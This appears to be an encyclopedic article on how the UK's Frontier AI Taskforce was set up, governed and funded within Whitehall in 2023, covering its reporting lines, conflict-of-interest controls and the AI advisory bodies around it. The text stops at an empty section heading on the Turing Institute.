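# The UK Frontier AI Taskforce and its place in Whitehall in 2023

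## The new department, the existing AI bodies and the creation of the Taskforce

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a small research and policy team inside the UK government in 2023. It worked mainly on frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time, whose abilities are the least well known. Rishi Sunak's government announced the team in April as the Foundation Model Taskforce, renamed it in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was eleven weeks old when the government announced the team, and its chair also reported to the Prime Minister.

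Whitehall, as the UK's central government is known, already had a policy office for AI, a centre for data ethics and a council of outside advisers. The country also had a national research institute. The Taskforce's place among these bodies depended partly on the ordinary working rules of British government departments.

### How a department works, and how DSIT began

A secretary of state leads the department, approves its key decisions and answers for them in Parliament. The junior ministers are ministers of state and, below them, parliamentary under-secretaries of state. They carry out the duties that the secretary of state delegates to them and also answer to Parliament, but the secretary of state remains ultimately accountable, according to *Government ministers*, an explainer from the Institute for Government think tank.

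The permanent secretary is the department's most senior civil servant, who advises the secretary of state and manages the staff and budget. The permanent secretary is normally also the accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends its money. The Institute for Government's *Permanent secretaries* lists four tests for this spending: regularity, propriety, value for money and feasibility (roughly, whether it is lawful, proper, worth the price and workable). A permanent secretary who objects to a minister's spending decision can ask for a letter of direction, a formal instruction to go ahead. Ministers answer for policy and the permanent secretary for spending. This division also applies to a new team inside a department, however closely the Prime Minister follows its work.

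Sunak created DSIT on 7 February 2023, in a reorganisation that also produced new departments for energy and for business and trade. *Making Government Deliver for the British People* (2023), the UK government policy paper that announced the change, described DSIT as a merger of the research and innovation parts of the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) with the digital policy parts of the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). The National Audit Office's *Departmental Overview 2022-23* (2023) counted the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government from the centre, as a third source. AI appeared only once among DSIT's six priority outcomes, in a phrase about regulation, and nothing in the list suggested an AI research team.

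DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants, and the Treasury's plans gave it £38.2 billion for the three years from 2022–23. That total included its predecessors' funding in the first year, and most of it was for capital programmes such as research and digital infrastructure. The department's own management was still incomplete. According to DSIT's *Annual report and accounts 2023–24* (2024), the departmental board dated from April 2023 and the audit, risk and assurance committee only from September. In November the National Audit Office found that DSIT had not yet settled its operating model, the plan of how its parts fit together. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Heloise Dunlop defended the department after a later government broke it up in 2026, but accepted that it had at first struggled to exert influence across government.

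Michelle Donelan became DSIT's Secretary of State on 7 February 2023. Chloe Smith covered her maternity leave from 28 April to 20 July, and so was in post when the Taskforce got its chair. Viscount Camrose joined on 7 March as Minister for AI and Intellectual Property. Because he sat in the House of Lords and could not take questions from MPs, Paul Scully answered for the department in the Commons. Scully was Minister for Tech and the Digital Economy from 7 February to 13 November. Camrose and Scully were both parliamentary under-secretaries, the lower of the two junior ministerial ranks. Sarah Munby was permanent secretary, and therefore accounting officer, throughout the Taskforce's life.

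### The bodies that already worked on AI

Five older bodies matter for the Taskforce's history: three teams of civil servants, an advisory committee and a research institute outside government.

| Body | Began | Who worked in it | Legal position | Place in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office for AI | 2018 | Civil servants | Unit of a department | DSIT |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) | 2018 | Civil servants, with a board of paid outside advisers | Unit of a department, with no statute of its own | DSIT |
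| AI Council | 2019 | Unpaid outside experts | Advisory committee, with no statute of its own | Advised ministers; the Office for AI supplied its secretariat |
| Alan Turing Institute | 2015 | The Institute's own researchers and staff | Charity and company limited by guarantee | Outside government, with a public research council as main funder |
| Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) | 2021 | Civil servants | Unit of a department | Cabinet Office |

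The Office for AI was the government's AI policy team. It grew out of the AI Sector Deal of April 2018, a £1 billion package of support from government and industry, which it was responsible for delivering. Its first head was Sana Khareghani, a civil servant and computer scientist, and the office was shared between BEIS and DCMS, as Research Professional News (2018) reported. Sunak created DSIT from those two departments in 2023, which brought the office under a single secretary of state. By then its main task was to oversee the National AI Strategy. It later became part of DSIT's AI Policy Directorate.

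The CDEI worked on the trustworthy use of data and AI. Its early research dealt with online targeting and bias in algorithmic decisions. Ministers at first promised to make it independent in law, and in the meantime it operated as an "expert committee" funded by DCMS, with no legal identity of its own. They dropped the promise in September 2021. In *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021), John Whittingdale, then the minister for data, told Parliament that the government had no plans to put the CDEI on a statutory footing and would not require it to report to Parliament separately from its department. From then on, its main role was to work with partner organisations to put the government's data and AI policy into practice in fields such as recruitment, transport and social care.

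The CDEI also had an advisory board, and the two are easy to confuse because ministers called both an "expert committee". The board's members came from outside government and contributed expertise to projects. The terms of reference in the UK government's *Advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021) gave them no responsibility for the CDEI's budget, its daily operations or the final approval of its publications. Officials ran the CDEI and stayed when the board closed in September 2023.

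The AI Council was an advisory committee with members from business, universities and the public sector. They served voluntarily and in a personal capacity, for terms of up to three years. The UK government's *AI Council Terms of Reference* put the commitment at about two days a quarter. The Council advised the Office for AI and the rest of government on priorities for AI policy, and it tried to raise public understanding of AI and encourage businesses to adopt it. Its chair was Tabitha Goldstaub, co-founder of the technology festival CogX. Other members included Lila Ibrahim of DeepMind, Marc Warner of the AI company Faculty and Adrian Smith, who ran the Alan Turing Institute. The Council held its last meeting on 21 June 2023, three days after the government named the Taskforce's chair.

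The Alan Turing Institute is the national institute for data science and AI, but it is not part of the civil service. Five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, UCL and Warwick) founded it in 2015 with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder of research. It began with data science and added AI to its remit in 2017. A board of trustees governs the Institute, but ministers had influence through funding, since EPSRC is its main funder and belongs to UK Research and Innovation, the funding agency that DSIT sponsored. The Institute did its own research and advised government. It wrote guidance on AI ethics for the public sector with the Office for AI, and it worked with GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and the Ministry of Defence. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024) records new core funding of £100 million over five years,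 agreed in 2024. The Taskforce's start-up funding was also £100 million.

The CDDO, created in April 2021, dealt with the government's own use of technology. It led the digital, data and technology function, the specialists who build and run the government's digital services. It sat in the Cabinet Office until July 2024, when a newly elected government moved it to DSIT, and in January 2025 it became part of a new Government Digital Service there. In 2023, therefore, DSIT made AI policy while the CDDO, in the Cabinet Office, led on the government's use of digital technology, and the Taskforce's mission involved both.

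DSIT and its units plainly lacked expertise in frontier AI. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote in its first progress report that in June 2023 the department employed only one frontier AI researcher, with three years of experience in the field. He was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had put a PhD on hold to join in April. The count comes from the Taskforce's chair, who was recruiting at the time and had a reason to stress the gap, and it leaves out the Alan Turing Institute and the intelligence agencies. Still, none of the five bodies had the job of testing the newest models before or after companies released them.

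### From the Foundation Model Taskforce to the Frontier AI Taskforce

The government first mentioned the Taskforce in March 2023, in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of its foreign and security strategy. On 24 April, Sunak and Donelan announced an initial £100 million for it in a government press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. Its original name referred to foundation models, AI systems such as those behind ChatGPT that are trained on huge amounts of data and can perform many different tasks. The Taskforce was to copy the Vaccine Taskforce of the Covid-19 pandemic and bring government and industry experts together. While it had no chair, Matt Clifford, who chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of high-risk science, advised ministers on its development.

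On 19 September, Donelan set out the Taskforce's mission in a written statement to the UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). The Taskforce was to build up research on AI safety, strengthen the UK's AI capability and deliver uses of frontier models in the public sector. All three aims had been present in April, but the balance between them was very different then.

In April the UK government put the economic case for the Taskforce first. It wanted the country to have "sovereign capabilities", meaning foundation models and computing power of its own, and it wanted public services and businesses to adopt the technology widely. It planned to spend the Taskforce's money on infrastructure for foundation models and on public service procurement, and expected the first pilots in public services within six months. Doctors and teachers were the main examples of people who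 would benefit. The Taskforce was also to help steer around £900 million of separate funding for a supercomputer and other computing facilities. Donelan called the safety and reliability of AI systems the greatest capability the UK could develop, and promised that the Taskforce would put it first. But the argument for safety in April was largely that people and firms would not adopt systems they could not trust.

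By June the Taskforce's priorities had changed. On 18 June the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* announced Ian Hogarth's appointment as chair. Hogarth was a technology investor who had founded the start-up Songkick and had co-written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018. A key focus for the coming months was now safety research before an international summit on AI safety, which the UK was to host that autumn. The Taskforce would study the risks of AI and inform work on international standards, and AI companies had agreed to give it early or priority access to their models for research. Smith and Sunak still spoke of growth and better public services, and building UK capability remained an aim, but the announcement did not mention the pilots or the procurement. Computer Weekly's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI Foundation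 Model Taskforce* described the team simply as a taskforce on AI safety.

The summit is the most likely reason for the change. It gave the government a fixed date by which it needed something to show on safety, while the other two parts of the mission had no comparable deadline once the pilots were no longer mentioned. Hogarth, the new chair, was also interested in safety. When he took the post, he described it as a field with too few resources at a time when models were becoming more powerful.

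On 7 September the government adopted the name Frontier AI Taskforce. The Taskforce said the name reflected the risks that more capable models might bring, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It argued that a neutral third party had to develop evaluations, the systematic tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". Eleven weeks after Hogarth's arrival, the research team had more than 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI, compared with the three years the department had started with. This figure measures recruitment, and the team had not yet published any test results.

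After the Taskforce was renamed, Hogarth and Donelan described its purpose differently. In the progress report, Hogarth described the Prime Minister's mission as a single task, to build a research team that could evaluate risk at the frontier of AI. Twelve days later, Donelan's statement to Parliament still included all three parts of the mission, among them the public-sector uses. The government resolved the difference in November, when it turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, a permanent body for the safety work, and left the other two parts to the rest of DSIT.

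## Who the Taskforce answered to

Ian Hogarth, the Taskforce's chair, reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology. The civil servants who worked with him came under DSIT's permanent secretary, who was also responsible for the Taskforce's money. The Taskforce therefore had direct access to the Prime Minister's office but remained subject to ordinary departmental rules.

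The closest thing the Frontier AI Taskforce had to public terms of reference appears to be a paragraph of background at the end of its first progress report, from September 2023. The government had given more detail about the AI Council and the CDEI's advisory board by publishing terms of reference for both, although they only gave advice.

### From the chair to Parliament

DSIT's web page *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024) describes Hogarth as a direct appointee of the Secretary of State. Ministers usually make such appointments to short-term advisory roles, such as leading a review, and the offices have no basis in statute, according to DSIT's *Registers of interest in DSIT* (2024). Hogarth had the larger task of building a research team, but he was unpaid and did the work on top of his job as an investor. On 12 September he gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications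 and Digital Committee's inquiry *Large language models* (2023). He recalled his instructions as "You report to me and the Secretary of State for DSIT", where "me" was evidently Rishi Sunak.

The officials' chain of command had more steps, which Michelle Donelan set out in her statement to Parliament on 19 September. A team of civil servants worked under a DSIT senior responsible officer, the official who answers for delivering a government programme. That officer reported to Sarah Munby, the permanent secretary and accounting officer, and DSIT's ministers answered to Parliament. Donelan did not name the senior responsible officer, who may have been Ollie Ilott, the Taskforce's director and the leader of its civil servants.

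Donelan said that the research team would "sit alongside" these civil servants, but did not make clear whether the senior responsible officer also oversaw the researchers. Yarin Gal, their research director, remained an associate professor at Oxford. Munby was responsible for the researchers' costs, regardless of who managed them day to day.

The government did not explain what would happen if the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State wanted different things from the Taskforce. Hogarth's account of its mission was narrower than Donelan's. At the September hearing, Baroness Harding asked him whether the Taskforce was there to reduce risks rather than to create opportunities. He called it "a sequencing challenge" in which national security risks came first, partly because Sunak had arranged a summit for November and the Taskforce had to deliver on "his mandate". In practice, the Prime Minister's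 priority decided the order of the work, and work on UK capability and public services was left until later.

Parliament, however, got most of its answers from DSIT. Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October. A week later, Donelan (2023) explained the new body to Baroness Stowell, chair of the Lords committee, in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, and presented a policy paper on it to Parliament. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, answered written questions about the Taskforce, and DSIT's senior officials dealt with the committees.

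### Agility under the ordinary rules

When the UK government appointed Hogarth in June, it promised that the Taskforce would operate with the "same agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce, so that it could make decisions quickly. The two teams were structured similarly. The Vaccine Taskforce, which secured the UK's Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, also sat inside a department, and its unpaid chair, the venture capitalist Kate Bingham, reported to the Prime Minister. But the announcement did not specify which decisions Hogarth or his director could make alone, or how much they could spend without further approval.

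By September the promise sounded more limited. The Taskforce called itself a start-up inside government, but one that "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". The Treasury controlled its spending as it did the rest of DSIT's, which normally means that a department needs approval for commitments above a set limit. Its appointments followed DSIT's policy on conflicts of interest, and its appointees were subject to the standard business appointment rules, which restrict the jobs people can take after they leave government. The June promise of "delegated authority" is compatible with these rules if it meant that Munby let the Taskforce's managers decide ordinary matters themselves, but it cannot have meant a budget outside the usual controls.

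In practice, the Taskforce had the most freedom in recruitment. After 11 weeks Hogarth had ten researchers with frontier AI experience, from PhD holders to professors. The Taskforce could also take people on flexible terms, as it did with Gal and with two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, who came on secondment. Hogarth attributed the speed to a "forceful effort" by civil servants and mentioned no exemption from normal procedures, so political backing probably explains the pace more than any change in the rules.

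Pay was a harder problem. Hogarth told the peers that the people he wanted could earn ten times as much by staying in the private sector. In its second progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce admitted that it could not compete on pay and was relying on its mission to attract recruits.

The Taskforce had no legal power over AI companies, which gave it access to their models voluntarily. The permanent institute had none either. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that the institute would not be a regulator and would have no responsibility for decisions to release models.

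### What the link to No 10 brought

Ilott came to the Taskforce from Downing Street, where he had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office, the officials who handle his daily business on home affairs. He had also led the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team in the first year of the pandemic. Hogarth publicly thanked Sunak for releasing Ilott. Hogarth was a chair from outside government, still learning the civil service's vocabulary, and he now had a director who knew how to get decisions out of the centre of government.

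No 10's data science team, 10DS, worked with the Taskforce on computing. The researchers needed it for fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a particular purpose) and for interpretability research (studying how models work internally). DSIT had only just begun to hire such researchers, so it probably did not already have suitable facilities.

Sunak's own standing mattered most in dealings with the AI companies. He announced that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI would give the Taskforce access to their models. On 8 November Matt Clifford, one of his representatives for the summit, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) inquiry that the government was still negotiating detailed agreements with the three companies, and that commercial secrets, intellectual property and security made the documents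 very complex. He said the government was not asking for the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because it wanted to test models in the form that the public would use. It had secured "logging-free access", so that the companies would not use its test inputs in later models. At the summit, nine companies agreed to tests before release, but Clifford told the MPs that this commitment was not binding and that the companies could in theory walk away.

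Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor and former AI Council member who gave evidence beside Hogarth, supported this kind of backing from the top. He had learned at Amazon that new technology needs senior people who understand it and can win over the rest of an organisation. But he argued that a central group of specialists takes in deep expertise quickly and then struggles to spread it to the teams that could use it. The Taskforce was such a group, and being close to No 10 did not give it a way to get its expertise to hospitals or schools.

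Clifford and his fellow representative, Jonathan Black, were the summit's "sherpas", who prepare a meeting of governments on a leader's behalf. This job was separate from Hogarth's and did not put them in charge of the Taskforce. Both came from outside for a few months, Black from a fellowship at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, for which he was on leave from the civil service, and Clifford from Entrepreneur First, the investment company he ran. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* dates his role from 1 August to 2 November 2023 and lists it as a DSIT appointment, even though his title was the Prime Minister's Representative. Clifford was also vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board, which Donelan said would unite its work with the summit preparations.

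Hogarth's two superiors, Sunak and Donelan, chaired parallel sessions on the summit's second day. Sunak's session with allied governments was on security and led to the agreement on testing models. Donelan's was for ministers from all 28 countries. The Taskforce supplied technical material for the summit, and its researchers presented early findings at the start of the roundtables.

Emran Mian was the permanent official in this group. As DSIT's director general for digital technologies and telecoms, he held the rank just below permanent secretary. He and Clifford gave evidence together two days before Clifford's last day, and Mian explained the new institute's purpose, recruitment and funding. In the civil service a director normally reports to a director general, so Mian was probably the link between Ilott and Munby, although Donelan did not mention one in her statement.

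Henry de Zoete also advised Sunak and the Deputy Prime Minister on AI. Lord Evans, chair of the Committee on Standards in Public Life, understood that de Zoete would coordinate AI strategy across government and wrote to ask him for a meeting. Evans wrote to Camrose at DSIT to ask about the government's progress on the committee's recommendations about AI.

The dual reporting line may have ended when the Taskforce became a permanent body. When a peer asked in April 2024 how the AI Safety Institute would report its findings to Parliament, Camrose (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied in May that it reported directly to the DSIT Secretary of State, without mentioning the Prime Minister. Because the question was about Parliament, his answer does not prove that the institute had stopped reporting to the Prime Minister. In July 2026 a minister in a later government said that the institute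 would become part of a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported.

### The £100 million

Camrose (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described the £100 million as "start-up funding" in September. Mian told MPs in November that the money covered the financial years 2023–24 and 2024–25, an average of £50 million a year, and that the government would continue funding at that level until the end of the decade. The National Audit Office's *DSIT overview 2023-24* (2024) put spending by the department and its public bodies at around £13 billion in 2023–24, so the Taskforce's average annual budget was less than half of one per cent of that total.

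Three weeks after Mian's evidence, Camrose discussed the institute's funding at the final hearing of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023) inquiry. Harding believed the institute had £100 million a year, but Camrose put it at about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade, or £400 million in total, as long as the institute continued to show its value. Camrose did not explain why his annual figure was higher than the average Mian had implied, though the government may have expected costs to rise as the team grew.

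All these figures are amounts the government planned to spend. In September Hogarth said that the money had so far gone mainly on recruiting researchers, and Harding remarked that £100 million would buy quite a lot of them. In November she asked how much the institute had spent that year. Camrose gave no amount but said that most of the money went on staff and outside experts, and some on computing and a secure place to work. He offered a written breakdown. The Taskforce did not have separate accounts, and had promised in its progress report that its spending would appear in DSIT's accounts.

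### Hogarth's investments

Hogarth's own investments were the clearest test of the arrangement. He was a partner in the venture capital fund Plural and had personally invested in AI companies, including some in the field the Taskforce was to examine. When the government announced his appointment, it said he would sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe, and promised that the measures would apply from the start of his role.

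Munby, DSIT's permanent secretary, handled the matter of Hogarth's investments. Hogarth told the Lords committee that he and Munby had gone through every investment he had made, decided which ones fell within the Taskforce's scope and agreed what to do about each. He said this was "reasonably expensive" for somebody in an unpaid job. Stowell thanked him for taking the role but wanted the steps made public, for his own protection as much as anyone's. Hogarth said that he welcomed scrutiny, but that there was reason to wait because sales of his investments were still going through.

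Ben Brooks, the head of public policy at the AI company Stability AI, testified at the same hearing and praised Hogarth's appointment. DSIT later listed Stability AI among Hogarth's investments that conflicted with his role. Nothing in the exchange suggests that the shareholding influenced either man, but a published list would have let the peers take the connection into account.

Stowell wrote to DSIT on 22 September. Munby (2023) replied on 19 October that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement of the measures, but that it was too commercially sensitive to publish. She offered a summary and a meeting instead. The summary named no companies and described the measures as still being put in place, four months after Hogarth had started. At the end of November, Stowell told Camrose that she was still in discussion with Munby.

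DSIT published *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* on 18 October 2024, sixteen months after his appointment. It lists four investments directly within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth had sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and also in Faculty, an AI company outside the scope. He had arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions about companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share what he learned as chair with his outside businesses. He continued to work at Plural, but took no part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the Taskforce's scope.

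The most important term was that Hogarth sold his shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, whatever they were worth at the time of sale. He therefore could not profit from a rise in their value while he was in the post, which largely resolves the worry about the slow sales. Anthropic was the most sensitive case because it was one of the three companies that had promised the Taskforce access to their models.

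By DSIT's account, Munby's controls were strict, but the public had to wait more than a year to judge them. DSIT was quicker when Clifford became the Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser in January 2025, and had made his terms public by 24 February, six weeks after he started. They required him to try to sell his own stake in Faculty at no more than its value when he signed.

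## Outside experts, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the Alan Turing Institute

At the start of June 2023, the government had two boards of outside experts advising it on AI, the AI Council and the CDEI's advisory board. By mid-September, the Council had held its last meeting, the CDEI's board had closed, and the Taskforce had a board of its own.

### Three advisory boards

| Board | Who sat on it | What happened in 2023 | What followed |
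|---|---|---|---|
| AI Council | Experts from business, universities and the public sector | Last met on 21 June; members' terms ended | DSIT planned a wider group of expert advisers |
| CDEI advisory board | Outside experts on data and AI | Closed on 9 September | DSIT drew on a broader pool of people, without a formal board |
| Taskforce advisory board | AI researchers, security officials, a doctor and an investor | Announced on 7 September | The board continued under AISI |

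Paul Scully (2023), in *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*, explained the end of the Council to Parliament on 26 October. He said that the members' terms were over and that DSIT would set up a larger group of advisers on AI and its other priorities, which all the current members could join. He had also been asked whether any Council members belonged to the Taskforce and what each body's terms of reference were. He did not say whether any did, and he gave no terms of reference for the Taskforce. He still called the Taskforce by its old name, seven weeks after it had changed.

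In *A New National Purpose*, Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues (2023) recommended dissolving the Council because they thought it had failed. The report came from the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, and was backed by William Hague, a former Conservative leader. They argued that the government's advisers had missed the importance of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, until ChatGPT was headline news, and that ministers should turn instead to younger researchers and the leading technology companies. The Council met for the last time eight days after the report came out. But the government had already promised in its AI white paper in March to review the Council's role, so the report may have had little to do with the decision to end it.

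DSIT told the members of the CDEI's board in August that the board would close, and closed it two days after the Taskforce announced its own board. The government did not announce the closure publicly and updated the board's web page without alerting subscribers, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board*. Neil Lawrence, the interim chair, said nobody had discussed the decision with him beforehand. In October Camrose told Parliament that the members' fixed terms had ended and that the CDEI would consult a broader range of experts from across DSIT.

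A former member, who spoke anonymously, told Computer Weekly that the board could have continued. This person said ministers had lost interest in the CDEI as four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state came and went, and thought No 10 was concentrating on future, existential risks to avoid looking closely at how public bodies were already using AI. The word of an unnamed person who had just lost a post is weak evidence of No 10's motives. The same person's complaint about the CDEI's work on transparency is easier to check, and MPs repeated it in November. Other former members wrote warmly about the CDEI's projects, and the anonymous critic also praised its staff.

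The Taskforce's board had seven members at first. Two were AI researchers: Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and Paul Christiano, who had led a safety team at OpenAI. Three were serving security officials: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The other two were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a general practitioner who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, and Matt Clifford, the board's vice-chair. The Taskforce explained that several risks from frontier AI touched on national security. Like the older boards, the new one brought outside opinion into government, but it also introduced AI researchers to the officials who already dealt with cyberattacks and biological threats.

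Baroness Harding objected to this choice when Hogarth appeared before the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September. She said the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Hogarth had just cited the Warnock report, which shaped British law on IVF and embryo research, as an example of a state understanding a new technology. Harding pointed out that Mary Warnock was a philosopher, not a biologist. She doubted that a team of AI researchers could design safeguards for everyday life, and mentioned the months that peers had just spent on online safety.

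Hogarth asked for patience because the Taskforce was 11 weeks old and would add more members. He said it had started with national security because people were warning of serious increases in risk, and that it would build up its other expertise in parallel. To show that security failures hurt ordinary patients, he recalled the WannaCry cyberattack, which had disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts and caused £90 million of damage. He also cited Stokes-Lampard as a member with a different point of view, who could speak for doctors whose patients had used ChatGPT to diagnose themselves.

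WannaCry was a fair reason to start with security, but Harding's point about who would think about the other harms still stood. Stokes-Lampard knew about medicine, but the board still had no ethicist. The Taskforce found some of this expertise outside the board in October, when it brought in Rumman Chowdhury, who had run Twitter's team on machine learning ethics, to work on AI's effects on society. In May 2024 AISI's *Fourth progress report* still described the board as "National Security, technical and other specialists".

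### The CDEI and the question of bias

The CDEI's officials kept working after their board closed. Two of their main subjects were bias and transparency, and the Taskforce had also begun to work on bias. At the Bletchley summit, Taskforce researchers demonstrated a language model that gave less ambitious advice when a question hinted that the user was working class. Clifford described the demonstration to MPs on 8 November and said he considered bias a safety risk.

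The Taskforce tested general-purpose models built by a few companies, while the CDEI wrote guidance and standards for the many organisations that used algorithms to make decisions. The two jobs overlapped because a council or employer that used a biased model might make biased decisions, so neither team could deal with the whole problem alone.

At the same hearing Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked whether the British safety institute would give regulators technical guidance on subjects including discrimination by algorithms. Kamala Harris, the US vice-president, had said a week earlier that the new American institute would do so. Emran Mian replied that it was slightly too early for a definitive answer, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He pointed to the CDEI, which had already produced an algorithmic transparency standard without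 waiting for a safety institute. The standard, released in November 2021, asks public bodies to publish a record of the algorithmic tools they use.

Clark replied that the standard was voluntary, that public bodies had issued only six reports under it, and that the white paper did not mention it. He compared the standard with a draft American order that gave every federal agency 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer and set out a long list of duties for that officer. Mian accepted that the standard was voluntary and needed more work, but left open whether the institute or another part of government would do it.

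Mian was right that DSIT already had people working on the subject. But only six reports had come from the whole public sector, and the CDEI had no power to demand more. The Taskforce also relied on voluntary cooperation, from AI companies, but the Prime Minister had asked the companies himself and announced their agreement, whereas the government had not promoted the CDEI's standard even in its own white paper.

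The CDEI was a small unit. It had 29.9 full-time equivalent staff at the end of March 2023, according to Ian Murray (2025), in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, and about 32.9 a year later. Murray, answering for DSIT as a minister in the next government, at first declined to give the 2023 figure because the CDEI had still been part of DCMS on that date. Sunak had created DSIT seven weeks earlier, and the government announced the Taskforce's first £100 million three and a half weeks later. The CDEI's move to DSIT was therefore either unfinished or only just complete when the funding was announced.

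On 6 February 2024 the CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The unit said that the new name reflected its mission more accurately, and stressed its tools for helping businesses and public bodies adopt AI responsibly (Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, 2024). The new name dropped the word "ethics", but Murray later confirmed that the remit had stayed the same.

DSIT broke up the unit in January 2025. The work on algorithmic transparency and the public sector's use of AI went to the expanded Government Digital Service, where it joined the CDDO's former data ethics team. The work on AI assurance (checking and showing that a system does what it should) went to a new AI Opportunities Unit, and the researchers who studied public attitudes went to a team on digital inclusion. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025)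 presented the change as a way to put specialists closer to the people adopting AI. None of the three teams went to AISI. The move to the Government Digital Service answered Clark's question about transparency after fourteen months, by placing the work with the officials who ran the government's own technology.

### One researcher, or a whole research base

Lawrence had served on both of the boards that ended. Three days after the CDEI's board closed, he sat beside Hogarth before the Lords committee and heard him repeat his claim about DSIT's "one lone researcher". Lawrence told the peers that such talk of missing expertise left him "a little annoyed". He said he had worked with the government for seven years and was himself at the frontier of these technologies.

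He also listed programmes that already had public money, including a £30 million research hub on trustworthy autonomous systems, run mainly from Southampton, and a newly announced £30 million hub on responsible AI. He credited both to the AI Council's work with UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), whose budget he put at about £7 billion a year. By comparison, he thought the Taskforce was getting a great deal of attention for a small investment. Lawrence believed its £100 million would last five years. Mian later said it covered two, which makes the Taskforce's annual budget larger than Lawrence supposed but still less than one per cent of UKRI's.

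Hogarth and Lawrence were counting different people. Hogarth counted full-time DSIT employees with experience of frontier AI. Lawrence had in mind part-time advisers and academics with public grants; according to a correction to the transcript, he himself had served on the CDEI's board and, unpaid, on the AI Council. An adviser who comes to a few meetings a year cannot test a company's unreleased model, and a grant to a university does not give ministers staff who can. Hogarth's figure was therefore the relevant one for judging who could do the Taskforce's work from inside the department, and was misleading only as a description of the expertise available to the government as a whole.

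In written evidence to the same inquiry, the Alan Turing Institute (2023) partly supported both men. It said that most specialist AI expertise outside industry was in universities, not government. It therefore wanted academics to have early access to frontier models, and the government to share companies' data with them under confidentiality agreements. Macon-Cooney and colleagues disagreed about the universities. They thought the best knowledge of frontier AI was inside the companies, and that Britain's senior professors were often some way behind.

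The Taskforce recruited from both universities and industry. Yarin Gal came from Oxford and David Krueger from Cambridge, while Jade Leung, an expert on the governance of frontier AI, came from OpenAI. Hogarth reported ten researchers in September, and DSIT counted 14 when it answered a parliamentary question that autumn. On 30 October the Taskforce said that it had tripled its research capacity in seven weeks, measured by its researchers' combined years of experience, which had risen from 50 to 150. If the 150 years belonged to the 14 researchers DSIT counted, they averaged nearly 11 years each, compared with five in September. Senior recruits could explain part of the rise, and the total may also include people who joined after DSIT's count or worked part-time. AISI's *Third progress report* instead gave the number of new researchers, 23 since October.

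### Lawrence's case against a central team

Lawrence also criticised placing the researchers in a central team, which he said spreads its knowledge poorly. He drew on "absorptive capacity", a term from management studies for an organisation's ability to take in outside knowledge and use it. The alternative is to place specialists in the teams that have the problem, as Amazon did when Lawrence worked on its supply chain. These specialists understood the problem and felt responsible for it. He said that people without that understanding and responsibility introduced systems that did not work.

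A central team can make up for this weakness by choosing its projects carefully. Lawrence had chaired a group that suggested projects to the Taskforce on DSIT's behalf, and he liked the ones that would send Taskforce staff to work with people such as government call centre workers. His argument is strongest for public services, where thousands of people have to change how they work. It is weaker for testing frontier models, because only a few companies make them and a single team can test a model once for everyone who will use it.

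Lawrence also asked why the Ministry of Defence was not doing the security work, since the United States had given a similar task force to its deputy defence secretary. He had earlier advised the government to work with Canada and the other members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. He argued that the Americans would find it harder to ignore Britain and Canada together than either one alone. He suspected that much of this cooperation was already happening, partly through the Turing Institute, and admitted that his own group had not come up with any defence projects.

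The committee's chair moved on to the budget, and Hogarth did not reply. His advisory board is the closest thing to an answer, because it brought the head of GCHQ and other security officials to the Taskforce while leaving the researchers in a civilian department. This arrangement probably made it easier to recruit academics and publish results. Mian told MPs in November that the institute wanted to work as openly as possible, except on the most sensitive tests.

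### The Turing Institute and the Taskforce's partners

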